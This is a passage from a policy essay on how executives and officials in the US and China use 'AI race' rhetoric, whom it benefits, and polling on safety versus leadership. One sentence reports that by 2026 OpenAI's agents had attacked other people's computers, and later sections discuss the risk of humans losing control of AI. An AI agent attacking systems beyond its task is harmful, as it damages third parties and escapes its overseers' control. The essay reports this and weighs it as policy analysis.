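All six explanations are about what people say, so they don't show that America is racing harder than China or that China isn't competing. Edelman made this distinction in the conversation at Brookings. Asked whether people use the race to advance other objectives, he said both sides do, but he called the race "more instrumentalized" in America and more deeply built into the dynamic in China. He thinks Americans use it to rationalize their policies, particularly now that the domestic politics of AI are more complicated, while in China he sees a real political and economic imperative.

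If he is right, the amount of race language is a poor guide to how much a country cares about the outcome. An American company that wants a tax credit has to keep persuading lawmakers, while a government that has already decided to build its own chip industry doesn't need to persuade anyone.

Edelman based this judgment on years of working on technology policy, including as chief cyber diplomat in the Obama administration, and gave no count of statements to support it. The American half of his claim fits the record well. It accounts for Zuckerberg's statements, the requests about copyright and power plants, and Krishnan, who wants to win the race but doesn't believe in its best-known goal. It fits Amodei less well, because he has asked for expensive limits on his own industry and seems to mean what he says about a lasting lead. The belief that someone can win permanently probably explains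 the language of people like him better than the need to persuade Congress does, though he has to do that too.

The Chinese half of his claim is harder to check, because the imperative he describes should show up more in budgets and chip policy than in speeches. Beijing's huge effort to make its own chips supports his claim, but its reluctance to concentrate scarce chips in one giant AGI project does not.

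Edelman also raised the possibility that American words and actions may have helped create the rival that Americans describe. He said Xi would have wanted a domestic chip industry anyway, but building one is extremely expensive, and Xi might not have found enough support at home without American restrictions and statements to point to. Edelman expects it to take a decade to learn whether this happened, and thinks we may never know.

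## Who gains from race language, and who pays

R. David Edelman thinks Americans often use the race with China to justify policies they want for other reasons. *When the Chips are Down* (2026), a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces which policies Americans justified this way between 2017 and 2025. It concludes that race language was mostly used to support measures that benefit AI companies and their investors, and names Anthropic as an exception.

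Liu's Transformer article about the study draws on congressional testimony, corporate submissions to the government, advertisements and interviews with China specialists. One of the specialists, Samm Sacks, described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony is an early example. Abiri quotes his warning about facial recognition and the talking points prepared for the testimony, which called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook was therefore ready to use China as an argument against antitrust enforcement as well as new rules.

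AI companies also have personal ties to the officials they lobby. According to Transformer, Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the White House, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior AI appointees, was a managing director at Scale AI. Sam Altman, Alex Karp, Nvidia and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Each gift was less than half a percent of the $239 million the fund raised and probably bought little by itself, but an executive who knows the officials can at least get a hearing.

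### The study's limits

Transformer discloses funding ties for two of the study's four authors. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025, so a reader might wonder why Anthropic is the exception.

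Liu's article, though, calls Dario Amodei a key player in spreading the idea of a race to AGI. It also lists the foundation among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's chip policy, through its grants to the research organizations RAND and CSET and to a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Someone who agrees with Matthew Johnson that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy could instead read the same record as companies describing a real competitor and asking for help against it.

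It is also hard to know what to compare the record with. Companies mostly lobby for things that make them money, whatever arguments they use, so it is unsurprising that they do so when they mention China. One could test what the China argument adds by comparing OpenAI's requests in Washington with its requests to governments that are not trying to lead the world in AI. If it asks them for the same cheap power and free access to data, then the race is only how it words those requests for Americans.

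The most important policy to come out of race talk, the chip controls of October 2022, also did not help the industry as a whole. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that traces much of the work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. Whatever these people's reasons were, the controls cost Nvidia and AMD sales.

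### What each speaker stands to gain

The table below lists what several executives have asked for, or in Huawei's case supported, and how the policy affects their own companies.

| Speaker | Policy | What the business gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang (Nvidia) and Su (AMD) | Sales of less advanced chips to China | Chinese revenue and developers | A cut for the US government |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Tighter chip controls and compulsory safety tests | Chinese competitors with fewer chips | Little from the controls, more from the tests |
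| Altman (OpenAI) | Power plants, public money, free use of copyrighted works | Cheaper computing and training data | Very little |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Lighter regulation | Lower legal costs, faster releases | Very little |
| Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) | No safety-testing laws | Start-ups with lower costs | Very little |
| Karp (Palantir) and Wang (then at Scale) | More military spending on AI | Pentagon contracts | Very little |
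| Xu (Huawei) | A fully Chinese chip industry | Customers who can't rely on Nvidia | Years of work with weaker factories and tools |
| Liu Qingfeng (iFlytek) | A national AGI plan | Possible public money and orders | Very little |

Most of these executives ask for policies that would cost someone else money. Authors would lose licensing fees if OpenAI could train on their books for free, and taxpayers would fund the tax credits it wants. Nvidia loses chip sales under the export controls that Amodei wants.

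"Very little" may be too optimistic in the long run. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that once people connect AI with national security, the government has a reason to review and license American models too. The White House has already done something similar to Anthropic by stopping it from giving more companies access to Mythos.

Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, gain from U.S. export controls meant to weaken China. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) describes Huawei's combination of chips and software as a homegrown alternative to American platforms that appeals especially to countries shut out of Western technology networks. But the controls hurt Chinese companies that need the best chips. In both countries, then, the controls help some companies, such as Anthropic and Huawei, and hurt others, such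 as Nvidia and DeepSeek.

#### Is Anthropic an exception?

Chip controls cost Anthropic little because it does not sell chips. They reduce the computing power available to DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models are much cheaper than Anthropic's, and they may leave more of Nvidia's output for American buyers. So on chips alone, Anthropic looks like the other companies in the table.

However, Anthropic also says it has given up Chinese-owned customers. Giving up their revenue would be an odd choice for a company that cared only about money. The size of the loss depends on how much those customers would have spent, and Anthropic may have gained something in return, such as goodwill in Washington or fewer chances for competitors to distill its models.

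The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed strengthening the controls, according to Transformer. Those companies have wider businesses to protect than Anthropic does, but they would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

Amodei's request for compulsory tests would take Anthropic time and money, though large companies can afford tests more easily than small ones. Some of Anthropic's other requests would help it directly. Abiri notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted federal agencies to provide "classified threat intelligence", which could help the companies protect their models. Anthropic is a partial exception because it asks for more measures that would hurt its own business than the others do, but its best-known request is not one of them.

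### Profit, sincerity and truth

The table shows only whether speakers profit from their claims about a race, not whether they believe those claims or whether the claims are true, so we can't conclude from it that the race is a sham.

Jensen Huang profits if Washington believes that selling chips to China helps America, while Amodei profits if it believes that the sales hurt America. Profiting from a claim doesn't make it false, since one of the two men must be right unless chip sales make no difference at all.

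Profiting from talk of a race doesn't show whether someone believes it, partly because people choose their work. Someone who already thinks AI will decide the balance of power has a good reason to start an AI company or, like Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investment fund. But people also easily come to believe things that make them money.

Sincere people can be wrong, and a sales pitch can be right, as Zuckerberg's warning about Chinese facial recognition may have been.

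A speaker's interests do affect how much his statement tells us. Suppose there is an even chance that the chip controls have failed. If they have, a chip seller will say so 90% of the time. If they haven't, he will still say so 80% of the time, because he wants to sell chips in either case. Once he has said it, the probability that the controls have failed is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%,

which is hardly more than before. Now suppose an engineer with nothing to gain would also say it 90% of the time if it were true, but only 20% of the time if it were false. After hearing her, the probability is

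0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%.

These percentages are invented, but they show why an interested party's statement is weak evidence for a claim without being evidence against it. They also show why statements that are inconvenient for the speaker deserve more weight. Huang's admission that people smuggle computers with Nvidia's chips is stronger evidence than any of his remarks about winning, and so is David Sacks's admission that China was turning away the H200.

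Interests matter most when nobody can check the claim, as with Altman's story about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project".

### Testing whether an executive means it

Two ways to test someone's sincerity are to check whether they keep a position when it hurts their interests and whether they change it when their interests change.

AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* applies the second test to the whole industry. It cites Altman's Senate testimony as an example of how companies spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation", and says they dropped their "fickle" promises as power shifted in Washington. Altman did go from proposing a licensing agency in 2023 to calling prior approval disastrous in 2025, and then called for pacing frontier AI development in 2026.

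This record looks bad for Altman, but he may have changed his mind because the facts changed. By 2026, AI systems could do far more than in 2023, and OpenAI's own agents had attacked other people's computers. His change of position would be more convincing if he had made it when the new position was unpopular.

Zuckerberg's tone about China changed around the time American regulation became a bigger problem for him. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he was writing about the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". There is little sign that his position on China ever did Meta much harm.

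Alexandr Wang has also warned about the dangers of an AI race. In the year of his "AI War" advertisement, he co-wrote the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Rendall and colleagues quote its warning that officials in an AI race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" for fear of falling behind. The paper compares this to "global Russian roulette".

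Wang's Pentagon contracts don't fully explain his views, since Scale had no obvious commercial reason to publicize that risk. He may think America should compete hard in military AI without rushing toward superintelligence, which would make the two documents compatible, or he may have been writing for different readers.

Huang's views on exports have nearly always matched Nvidia's interests, so neither test is much use for judging his sincerity. His record would look the same whether or not he believed what he said. Marc Andreessen's opposition to AI safety laws is hard to judge for the same reason.

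Amodei does best on these tests. He has asked for chip controls since 2024, including under an administration that was loosening them, and he later asked his own industry to slow down. The weak bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 counts somewhat against him.

Amodei's critics more often accuse him of inconsistency. Babic and Wong (2026), who consider "AI race" a misnomer, complain in *Fortune* that Anthropic emphasizes safety at home while Amodei stokes a narrative of an arms race abroad. The Internet Governance Project finds it hard to imagine "a more incoherent policy stance" than Anthropic's, because the company wants international governance of AI but would deny chips to China, whose cooperation such governance requires.

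Chip controls and a slowdown conflict, even if a long American lead might make both possible. But an inconsistent plan is not a sign of bad faith. Somebody who only wanted an advantage over Chinese competitors could have asked for chip controls alone, which would have been much easier to defend.

### In defense of race language

The rivalry between the US and China is real, and even a short Chinese lead in an area like hacking could be dangerous, so someone has to warn the government.

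Officials also can't see what AI companies are building. Nearly everyone who understands the most advanced models works for a company that makes them, invests in one or hopes to be hired by one. If only people with no financial interest could warn the government, it would hear few warnings. It makes more sense to let executives speak and treat their requests with suspicion.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, early critics of race language, warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that the rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. But they also said it reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

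People who use race language can also support cooperation. Gina Raimondo, who was commerce secretary when the Biden administration imposed its chip controls, says in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026) that America needs to outcompete China on the technology while working with it on the risks.

Aschenbrenner goes further and argues that a lead can make AI safer. In his view, a country that is comfortably ahead can use some of its lead to do extra safety work at the critical moment, and can negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he is assuming America would actually use its lead this way, China would not attack first, and an American monopoly on superintelligence would not help a dictator take power in America.

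The defense works well for statements that China has strong AI companies and military ambitions. It works less well for statements that one country will win, because two countries can compete for decades without either winning. Amadori and colleagues quote a critic who says that the race to AGI exists, but mainly among companies based in the United States. If the critic is right, Altman has more reason to worry about Amodei than about Liang Wenfeng, but the US government is unlikely to subsidize OpenAI to compete with Anthropic.

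### Safety rules and cooperation

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would create three dangers: a rival might overtake America, the competition might lead to war, and humans might lose control of the AI. Race language could do the most harm by making loss of control more likely. Developers can build powerful AI faster if they don't make sure it does what people want, so a country that cares above all about being first will be tempted to spend less time on safety.

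If several developers could build a dangerous system and they disagree about the risk, the least cautious one decides for everybody, so caution by most of them may not be enough. Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

There is good evidence that people use the race to argue against safety rules. Trump did so when he refused to sign the May 2026 order on voluntary testing. It is less clear that America would have much stricter rules if nobody had mentioned China, since Trump reportedly dislikes regulation anyway.

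The evidence on cooperation is also mixed. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then went more than two years without another, a gap Xiao finds remarkable given how fast AI is developing. Race language may have contributed to the gap, but the countries also had a trade war and a change of American president in that period.

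Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's record suggests that race language does not prevent all cooperation. Transformer reports that in the spring of 2026 he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". By November he was preparing a dialogue with China on superintelligence. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

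But the race may have limited what the two governments could agree on. Trump approved the alert system when he met Xi in September, but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The fear of losing a lead matters most for an agreement to limit how fast AI advances, because that would slow development in a way that a hotline or an exchange of testing methods doesn't.

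### Can talk of a race start one?

The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge University, challenges the idea that AI is a zero-sum contest between two superpowers. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors worry that the idea's accuracy matters less than its ability to become self-fulfilling, meaning that even if it is false at first, people could make it true by acting on it.

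Applied to American executives, the argument goes like this:

1. They tell their government that China is racing to dominate AI.
2. The government believes them and tries to stay ahead, especially by restricting chips.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that America wants to hold their country back.
4. China starts racing in response.
5. Americans see this as proof that they were right, and race harder.

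Executives have certainly told the government this, but it is harder to establish whether they persuaded it. At the first of the hearings Leach studied, Senator Chris Coons of Delaware said he was concerned about how to promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy. That echoes what the industry was saying, but he could easily have thought it before.

Biden's senior officials believed in a race. Transformer quotes Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with these officials "came back to China". This doesn't show who convinced them. The US government also hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues cite the repeated loosening of chip controls as an example.

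Complaints in *Qiushi* about export controls and exclusive clubs suggest that Chinese leaders think America wants to hold them back. Those complaints are mostly about what America has done. Beijing would probably have drawn much the same conclusion if American executives had spoken more politely and Washington had imposed the same controls. If so, race language matters mainly because it helped bring about the controls.

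The claim that China responds by racing has the weakest evidence. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and developers adapted with more efficient models, better software and the chips they could still buy legally. Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports that some analysts think restrictions sped up China's technological progress by forcing it to rely on itself. It notes that nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without the restrictions, and its evidence that the pattern is repeating in AI comes from conversations in Tokyo with Chinese experts.

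Adapting to a shortage is also different from racing. A company that can't buy enough chips will try to use fewer, whether or not it wants to beat America. China has worked harder to make its own chips, but has not concentrated them in a single AGI project. Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the American narrative takes hold.

Americans who treated Chinese progress as proof of a race are easier to find. Sacks did so with R1, although a hedge fund manager's company had built it rather than a government program. After Kimi K3, officials discussed restricting Chinese models.

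The argument that American race talk could push China into a race has a timing problem. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017. If such talk could easily start one, China should be racing by now, but the people who make the argument generally say it isn't. They can answer that Beijing may not react until AGI seems close, and that its effort to build a chip industry is the beginning of a reaction. That may be true, but it means we can't yet test the most worrying part of their theory. The theory would be much stronger if Chinese officials cited American talk of dominance as a reason to start a large AGI program.

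### What the American public thinks

Americans generally want their country to lead in AI, but most don't want to give up safety rules for it.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher. About 56% chose 8 or higher, so the headline holds even if a 6 is too low to count as "crucial".

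Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June 2026 that 43% of 3,488 adults considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% considered it somewhat important. The 43% is lower than RAND's 72%, but the combined 77% is close to it, so the surveys may differ mainly in their answer options.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call leadership extremely or very important (54% compared with 34%). The difference by age was larger (56% of people 65 and older compared with 26% of those under 30).

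Pew Research Center also found that 36% of Americans think China is more advanced in AI, while 12% think the United States is. A third weren't sure. Sacks and Liang both say the United States is ahead, though they disagree about how far. Advertisements about China surging ahead may have helped create the opposite impression, and so may ordinary news about DeepSeek and Kimi, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

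RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more concerned about China taking the lead. RAND concludes that this concern comes from broader attitudes toward China rather than from fears about AI. An executive who mentions China may therefore be drawing on a worry that has little to do with his product.

Questions about trade-offs produce very different results. In a Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted to develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group associated with Eric Schmidt, who has spent years urging America to compete harder with China. The sponsor is therefore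 unlikely to have tried to get this answer.

The polling company Change Research asked people to choose between rules and beating China, which that question did not do. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. In the company's survey a year earlier, most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, so they did care about the competition.

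Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result from a poll that the Human Artistry Campaign commissioned. The campaign represents musicians, writers and other artists, many of whom want stronger copyright protection against AI companies, so the poll deserves some of the suspicion that a poll from OpenAI would.

People answering a survey don't have to live with the consequences of their answers. Andreessen could say that voters would choose differently if they understood what Chinese dominance would mean, and Amodei could say the same about losing control of AI.
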